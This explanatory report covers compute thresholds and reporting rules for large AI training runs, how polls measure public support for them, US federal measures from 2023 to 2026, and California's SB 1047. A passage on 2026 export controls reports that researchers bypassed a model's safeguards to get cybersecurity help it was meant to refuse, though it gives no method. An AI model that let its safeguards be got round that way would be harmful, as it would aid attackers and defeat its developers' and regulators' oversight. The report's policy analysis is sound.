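# Public acceptability of compute caps and reporting requirements for large AI training runs

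## What compute caps and reporting thresholds are, and how support for them is measured

Compute caps and reporting requirements are rules that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", it uses. Developers build the most capable AI models by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and computation on that scale is expensive and fairly easy to count. Since 2023 governments have used the amount of computation to decide which developers must report to them. Campaigners and some legislators have gone further, proposing limits on the computation itself or on the data centres (large buildings full of computers) where it takes place.

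Whether the public accepts these rules is separate from whether they would work. Someone may agree that a company should file a report but still reject a ban, or may tell a pollster that limits sound sensible and never think about them again. Knowing whom each rule would affect helps in judging the polls, and simple arithmetic is enough to work that out.

### Training runs and the units of compute

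In a training run, developers feed data to an AI model, and software repeatedly adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called parameters, to reduce its errors. These adjustments are calculated through multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. The most common figure in American law is 10^26 FLOP, which was the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI. The European Union uses 10^25.

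FLOP, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip running for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The difference matters in law because a threshold in FLOP applies to a training run, while a threshold in FLOP per second applies to a machine or a building, regardless of how its owner uses it.

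For a language model there is a simple estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with different letters, in its guidelines for AI developers. It holds for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

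A run at the American threshold is more than a thousand times larger than that. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The Commission's other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, and at 40% use an H100 would perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 25,000 chips would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

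A fleet of that size is realistic. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the total in the example above, partly because the A100 is a slower chip.

A strong home computer that manages 10^14 operations a second would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to complete the same 10^26-operation run. Nobody would cross this threshold by accident or at home. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the 25,000-chip example, which uses about 69 million chip-hours, would cost nearer $125 million. Either way,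 large companies and a few governments would pay.

A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP will cover more models over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 46 hours. The first model estimated to exceed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

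Chip performance per dollar has also risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that pace held for a decade, a $70 million run would cost about $1.3 million, which many ordinary firms could afford but hardly any households could. A fixed threshold would therefore come to cover mid-sized companies as well as the largest ones, but the claim that a threshold near 10^26 would reach people's own computers is far from true.

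### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for how capable, and how dangerous, a model will be. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts, falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

Compute also has practical advantages over a capability test. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas testers need a finished model. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Because runs that use more compute cost more, a high threshold leaves out universities and start-ups.

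Heim and Koessler point out, however, that compute only correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve reports and tests. The test results should then largely determine what precautions the developer must take.

By that reasoning, a reporting threshold relies little on compute as a proxy for risk, while a training cap relies on it almost entirely, since a run slightly over the ceiling is illegal even if the model would have been harmless. Supporters of a cap can fairly reply that if the run itself or the finished model is dangerous, testing after training is too late, and compute is one of the few things anyone can know in advance.

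Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability, partly because newer models gain so much from extra computation when they answer a question, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre with the same title as Heim and Koessler's. The study still regards compute as the best measure available before deployment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computation when answering. The proxy can also miss changes in what a finished model is able to do after further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

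Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends partly on how its compute is counted. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the European Commission lets developers leave the teacher's training out of the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard that kind of omission as a loophole. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training the stronger model it partly learned from. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. These details matter little when a rule only requires a report, because a borderline developer can simply file one, but under a cap they would determine whether a company had broken the law.

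### Five measures that polls often merge

A poll question about "limits on AI" or "regulating powerful AI" can refer to any of at least five measures, which bind different people and forbid very different things.

| Measure | Who bears the duty | What the duty is | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The developer | Tell a public authority about a model or its safety measures above a set amount of training compute | Failing to report, or reporting falsely; the run itself stays legal |
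| Licence | The developer | Get permission before a large run or release | Going ahead without permission |
| Know-your-customer rule | The cloud provider | Identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Renting to large customers the provider has not identified |
| Training cap | Anyone able to carry out a very large run | Stay under the ceiling | Every run above the ceiling, however careful the developer |
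| Data-centre cap | The builder or operator | Stay within a limit on the number or size of data centres | Building beyond the limit |

Reporting and licensing both begin with a developer sending documents to an agency. Under a reporting rule, the developer can carry on once it has informed the government, whereas a licence requires approval, which the government can refuse, make conditional, or take a long time to give. A person who trusts neither AI companies nor officials could reasonably want reporting but fear licensing.

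Specialists also blur the boundary between requiring permission and requiring monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs either a licence or monitoring. The distinction between strict and regulated is still useful because a single plan can contain both. Two of the proposals regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. Under either, a run of 10^26 would be legal with supervision, so calling the plan a ban or a licensing scheme would be only partly accurate.

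The know-your-customer rule comes from banking, where firms must establish who their clients are in order to catch money laundering. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government put the same duty on companies that rent out computing power, as Ansari recounts. Erben and colleagues see the rule mainly as a way to find undeclared training runs, and they expect cloud companies to resist anything that could compromise their clients' confidentiality. How intrusive the rule would be depends on what it covers. If it covered only customers who rent thousands of chips for weeks, it would affect few companies. If it extended to everyday use of AI models, it would begin to record what private individuals ask, which is a far more serious matter for civil liberties.

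Data-centre caps differ from the other measures because they restrict buildings, which may be used to train models, answer users' questions or store medical records. A developer kept from building in one county can still carry out a training run of any size elsewhere. People may also favour such a cap for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as electricity prices, water use or noise. Majority support for stopping a data centre is therefore weak evidence of majority support for limiting training, and vice versa.

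Any of the prohibitions can also be temporary. A moratorium on construction or on advanced AI development forbids as much as a permanent halt while it lasts, but it is probably easier to agree to because it leaves the final decision for later. The meaning of a poll question about a "pause" depends on how long the pause would last and what would end it, even if the wording mentions neither.

### How to tell whether people accept a measure

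Researchers have no settled definition of acceptability. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as the same thing. The review defines acceptance as willingness to use AI, which doesn't fit a training cap because the public doesn't use one. For a law, acceptability depends on whether people regard it as legitimate and tolerable. Researchers can measure this in several ways, but none is sufficient alone.

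The most common way to measure support is a support-or-oppose question, in which the pollster describes a measure and asks whether the respondent favours it, perhaps on a scale from strongly support to strongly oppose. These questions are cheap to run, and repeating the same wording each year gives a trend. But they don't require respondents to make trade-offs, so someone can support a reporting rule, a cap and faster AI development in three successive answers.

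A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, such as a cap on training or no new federal rules. The result depends heavily on those alternatives. A cap may beat "no new rules" but lose to a reporting requirement. In that case, a pollster who offers only the first pair will find a majority for the cap.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two policy packages side by side and chooses one. The packages differ in several features, such as the threshold, the penalty and the agency in charge, and a computer sets each feature at random. Over thousands of choices the other features average out, so the researcher can isolate the effect of each. For example, if respondents chose packages that exempt universities 56% of the time and packages without the exemption 44% of the time, the exemption would raise a package's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points.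 Respondents must choose a package even if they dislike both. Unless the researcher also asks whether they would accept the package they chose, the experiment shows which version of a cap they prefer but doesn't show whether they want a cap.

Ballots are the most demanding test of support because voters decide on a real text with real consequences, after a campaign in which both sides have made their case. But voters are a narrower group than the adults in a poll, and the text often concerns one project in one town. In candidate elections, AI is one issue among dozens, so salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or judge politicians, becomes decisive. A measure with 75% support but almost no salience may not change any votes.

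### What can distort the answers

The wording of a question can change how much support a survey finds, as two invented examples illustrate. The first reads: "Experts warn that powerful AI could threaten humanity. Do you agree or disagree that the government should limit dangerous AI training?" The second reads: "Some AI training runs use very large amounts of computing power. Should the government forbid runs above a set size, allow them but make companies report them, or do neither? You can also answer that you don't know."

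Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a pollster puts both versions to the same 100 people. Of these, 25 want to forbid the largest runs, 30 want reports only, 20 want neither, and 25 have never thought about it. On the second version, support for a cap is 25%. On the first, the 25 who want a ban agree, and so do the 30 who want reports, because "limit" could mean almost any rule. If the 25 without a view also agree, the pollster could report 80% support for limits on AI training, even though no one has lied or changed their mind.

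Agree-or-disagree questions invite acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Opt-in online panels have a related problem. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites Pew Research Center's finding that 4% to 7% of respondents from such sources give bogus answers that lean systematically positive. An error of that size matters much more when the result is 52 to 48 than when the majority is large.

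Survey answers are less reliable on unfamiliar subjects, because respondents who have no opinion often make one up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The polling company Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its surveys. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2022, 6% of people claimed to know a great deal about this person and another 6% a fair amount. Few voters can have a settled view of a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Offering a "don't know" option would help, but only 11% of the questions in a database of AI survey questions from 2014 to 2023 had one.

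The first question also includes an argument, but only for one side. Pollsters often have good reason to explain a subject that people know little about, and a balanced pair of arguments may come closer to what voters would hear in a campaign. But the resulting percentage can mislead when others quote it without the arguments that came before it. Earlier questions in the same survey can also influence answers without anyone noticing, because five questions about AI disasters put people in a different frame of mind from five about jobs and investment.

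A sponsor's interests can also influence a poll. Industry and campaign groups both commission polls, and both can choose which questions to ask and which results to publish. Dreksler and colleagues cite evidence from medicine, where researchers have linked industry funding to conclusions that favour industry and to unfavourable studies going unpublished. This does not show that any particular AI poll is biased, since an interested sponsor can pay for a well-made survey, but it is sensible to read the full questionnaire before the press release.

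Compared with these problems, the margin of error that pollsters report is a minor concern. For a random sample of 1,000 people, it is about three percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. It covers only the chance variation in who is sampled, not the effects of question wording. Strictly, it does not apply to non-random samples, which most AI opinion studies use. Of the 112 studies in the review that could be classified, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments.

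Almost all of this research concerns the general public. Surveys of policymakers are rare, and officials have reasons to be guarded in their answers. Their actions on bills are better evidence of their support, including whether they sponsor, amend, vote for or sign a bill, or let it die in committee. But these actions can also mislead, because a legislator may vote for a bill that is certain to fail, or oppose one mostly because of party or jurisdiction.

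## Reporting to the US government: the 2023 executive order and the 2026 voluntary framework

American reporting thresholds began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Section 4.2 of the order put duties on private companies, and most of those duties depended on compute. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

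### What companies had to report

A developer had to report if it was building, or showed an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Commerce could write its own technical definition of the models covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

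Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million. At that rate, the chips for a 10^23 run would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory or a small biotechnology company could afford. So the claim that a compute threshold affects only the richest developers holds for the general threshold but not for the lower, biological one.

Each developer's reports had to cover:

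- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done about the problems they found.

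Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the third item included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Developers had to report on an ongoing basis and include their plans. They therefore had to tell the government about a large run before starting it, though Section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse permission.

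Owners of large clusters had to report where the machines were and how much computing power they had. The order's provisional definition covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a fast network, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed. Colossus 2 now has about fifteen times the threshold capacity.

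These cluster reports could have served as a rough check on what developers said about their own training, since such runs require large clusters. A check would have been useful because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, American, European and British authorities have all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent way to verify them. The paper still credits the order with showing that a government can administer this kind of reporting.

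Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent the first mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. BIS would send the company further questions after each notification. A company that dropped out of scope would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports with nothing new in them. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

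### The know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers

Anyone who lacks a cluster can rent one, so the order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. These rules concerned only foreign customers and had two parts, one much more intrusive than the other.

Under one part, an American cloud provider would tell Commerce whenever a foreign person used its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional test, which very few customers would ever meet, was again 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. The report would name the customer and disclose that the run existed.

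The other part had no compute threshold. American providers would have to make sure that foreign companies reselling their services checked the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. Resellers would keep customers' names, addresses, email and telephone details, payment information that could include credit card numbers, and the IP addresses and access times used to verify identity. The requirement would cover a student abroad renting one small server, unless Commerce used its power to exempt that type of account.

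### What voters thought of the order

Soon after Biden signed the order, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for caution in AI development, polled 1,132 registered voters about it. According to AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order*, 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents, although Biden is a Democrat.

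One question in the poll was unusually close to the subject of training compute. According to the AI Policy Institute's summary, 71% thought that testing and monitoring of large, powerful training runs were important and should be made stronger, 10% thought such requirements put undue restrictions on AI companies, and 19% took neither view. The majority is far too large to be explained by careless or bogus answers, but the two positions are not exact opposites. Someone who thought the order's requirements were about right had no obvious option, and may well have chosen the first because it called monitoring important. The result is therefore good evidence that few voters saw monitoring as an undue restriction on companies, but weaker evidence that seven in ten wanted more of it than Biden had ordered.

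AIPI described some of the most popular provisions as stopping companies from training powerful models without Americans' knowledge. Under the order, however, developers had to inform only the Commerce Department, whose proposed rule promised to keep their reports confidential. Voters who wanted the public to know about large runs were therefore approving of more openness than they would have got.

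Ipsos, a commercial polling company that does not campaign on the issue, found similar support that November. *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe. This makes it less likely that AIPI's result came from its sponsor's choice of questions. But the Ipsos question matches a different part of the order, section 4.1, which told agencies to write guidelines and best practices, so it doesn't show what people thought about compulsory reports or compute.

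Support held up fairly well once the order became a campaign issue. By July 2024 Donald Trump had said he wanted to repeal it, and AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people what a second Trump administration should do. *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a Politico newsletter (Robertson, 2024), reported that only 43% of Republicans favoured repeal. That was still 20 points more than among Democrats, so party loyalty had some effect. The parties barely differed on regulation in general. Given a range of options, 31% of Trump voters and 30% of Biden voters wanted rules "as strict as possible", while 3% and 5% wanted to remove all regulations. Across the whole sample, 29% were not sure.

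Answers in the same survey varied widely with the alternatives offered, and a politician could have quoted either of two results in a speech about repeal. Respondents put keeping Americans safe from AI ahead of staying in front of China by 15 points. When the choice was between secure models that would keep advanced AI from China and less secure models that might protect free speech, they favoured the secure models by 43 points.

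### Objections to compulsory reporting

Apart from constitutional objections to compelled disclosure, the most basic complaint was about the law Biden used. He had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law meant to ensure the nation's defence. Critics could reasonably object to a president using such powers to routinely supervise a commercial technology, especially one Congress had never voted to regulate.

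Commerce answered this in its 2024 proposal. The Act lets the president demand information and records from any person to administer it, expressly including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The department argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know who is building the most capable ones, how reliable they are and whether a hostile power could steal them.

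This is a fairly convincing defence of collecting reports, but it would be a much weaker defence of a training cap, because the power to study an industry is very different from the power to forbid its work. People who feared that reporting would lead to something stricter had some basis for this, since Commerce itself wrote that the information would help the government decide "whether action is needed" to make the industry's products safe.

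Companies also had trade secrets to protect. A quarterly account of planned training runs would be useful to any competitor, and a description of how a company guards its weights would help someone trying to steal them. Commerce replied that it would treat every submission as confidential under the Act's protections. That addresses publication but can't rule out a leak or a break-in at the department, and a government file covering every leading developer would be an attractive target.

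The order included some privacy protections for cloud customers. Resellers would have to limit other parties' access to the identity records, and Commerce would have to avoid placing an undue burden on resellers. The required records covered who the customer was and how they paid, but not what they typed or stored. Providers could also watch for large runs without looking at content. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that Egan and Heim's version of the rule would have providers count the hours of chip time each customer uses. The same paper notes that customers could get around this by spreading a run over several providers.

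The privacy objection is much stronger against the identity checks than against the reports on training runs. A rule that covers every small foreign account collects a lot of personal data for each dangerous customer it might find. The checks are also hard to confine to foreigners, because a provider that must report foreign customers has to find out which ones are American.

Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing thresholds to decide who must report. Under a reporting rule, though, a developer whose model was wrongly included only had to do some paperwork.

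### The revocation in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled many of Biden's orders on a range of subjects. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. That order refers to Biden's as already revoked and directs officials to review agency actions taken under it, and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

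Accounts of the period often confuse the revocation of the 2023 executive order with Executive Order 14179. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, while the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* correctly dates the revocation to the first day of Trump's second term.

Commerce's quarterly reporting rule was four months old and still only a proposal when Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The 69% support that AIPI had measured for the policy did not prevent this, and neither AIPI nor Ipsos had published anything suggesting that voters would punish a candidate for repealing it. Trump could revoke the order without Congress because Biden had created the policy by executive action.

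### The June 2026 order on access before release

Seventeen months later, the Trump administration returned to the subject. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and officials began to worry about what would happen once anyone could use such models.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

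Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies first develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, then uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners.

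The order does not specify any amount of training compute. It covers a model that scores highly enough on the cyber test, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could be covered while one trained with 10^27 is not. Because the test is secret, however, a developer cannot work out in advance whether the order will cover its model.

Biden's reporting rule required companies to send documents but not their models. Trump's order invites them to hand over the model itself, which is far more intrusive for a company that accepts. Companies are no longer legally compelled to report, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

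### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government still resorted to compulsion. On June 12, BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for nineteen days.

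The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

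To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also agreed to restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Reporting duties therefore returned for one company, through a private settlement. In 2024 the same office, BIS, had published its proposed thresholds, explained its legal authority and given the public a month to comment.

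OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wider launch. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach were longing for Biden-style regulation.

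### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitments. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the results. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

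The outside audits could produce better information than the 2023 reports, which companies wrote about themselves. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the Accord, as signed, carries no penalties and does not require anyone to publish an audit. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whatever amount of compute they use. Of the four federal measures, only Biden's used a compute threshold.

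| Measure | What brings a company or model within it | What the company does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | More than 10^26 training operations (10^23 for biological data), or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second | Reports plans, security measures and test results, or the cluster's location and power | Compulsory until January 2025 |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | A high score on a classified test of cyber capability | Gives the government early access to the model | Voluntary |
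| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | A decision by BIS, after reports that researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards | Cuts off foreign nationals | Compulsory |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signing it | Adopts internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

A small doubt remains about the June order, because officials may use compute as an informal first filter and outsiders could not check. The administration completed the detailed framework in early August but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

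### Voluntary cooperation or legal duty

The administration defends its approach as collaboration with an industry it refuses to burden with regulation. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and spoke of its "tremendous self-policing aspect". Many of the administration's critics agree with him that the government should see powerful models before the public does. Most voters seem to agree too, since 68% in an AIPI survey that June backed a formal review before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The dispute is mainly over whether companies can really refuse and who can see the rules.

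The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's main product will not feel free to decline a request. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of this president, but lawyers advising businesses see the situation similarly. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI's behaviour in late June is consistent with that reading, though the company may simply have thought the request reasonable.

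If they are right, the United States replaced a compulsory reporting rule with something closer to a licence, while describing the change as deregulation. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the action against Anthropic on similar grounds and calls for Congress to pass its own framework.

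In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models and keep its tests classified. She wants it to publish a screening threshold, based on either compute or capability, so that developers can predict before a training run ends whether a review will follow. Compute suits this purpose more for its clarity than its accuracy. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on chip performance or the length of encryption keys. Because developers can keep a run just below a published threshold, she would use compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend, which is essentially the role it had in the 2023 order.

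The Accord drew the opposite criticism, that it compels too little. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for breaking their word. Some signatories had asked for more. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency and outside audits, and Elon Musk of xAI had publicly agreed.

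In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official examines the wording of the Accord. The official led a team at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord records that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. According to the official, a government lawyer would strike out both words because no one could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

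## California's SB 1047 and the state reporting laws that followed

While the Biden administration was developing its reporting rule, California nearly enacted a much more demanding law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the federal rule, but developers of models above the threshold would also have had to test them, submit to audits and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. By then, pollsters had reported public support ranging from 28% to 80%.

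### Which models SB 1047 covered

An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). The benchmark clause would have covered an equally capable model trained with less compute, but developers could not have been sure before a training run whether it applied to them.

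Lawmakers later removed that clause and added a cost threshold. Under the amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Wiener wanted the bill to be "light touch" and to leave out startups and people making smaller models. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the amendments, calls the new definition a severe weakening.

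The cost test matters because a fixed FLOP threshold reaches more developers as computing gets cheaper, whereas one in dollars doesn't. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million in the first year, and chips then deliver 49% more computation per dollar each year, the rate Epoch AI reports. After three years, $100 million would buy:

10^26 × 1.49^3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer could then use three times the original amount of compute before the bill applied. If a 10^26 run cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the dollar threshold would have determined from the start whether the bill applied.

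The $100 million cost threshold would have protected universities and small companies, but the law could have stopped covering a dangerous kind of model once it cost less than that to build. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recognised this problem. From 2027 a state agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold as evidence came in, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

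Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, warned that startups and academic institutions would soon pass the compute threshold. The cost test largely addresses this concern for new models. The concern was more serious for fine-tuning, or giving an existing model extra training, because at the time anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP took on a developer's duties, whatever the training cost. A week later Wiener exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

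Other critics objected to the cost test. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argues that the cost of a training run isn't always clear, and that a regulator would have reason to inspect companies' finances to check that they had stayed below the threshold. That would be intrusive, though mostly for companies spending close to $100 million on a single model.

### What developers and cloud providers had to do

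Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan that included tests. Before release, SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

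If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

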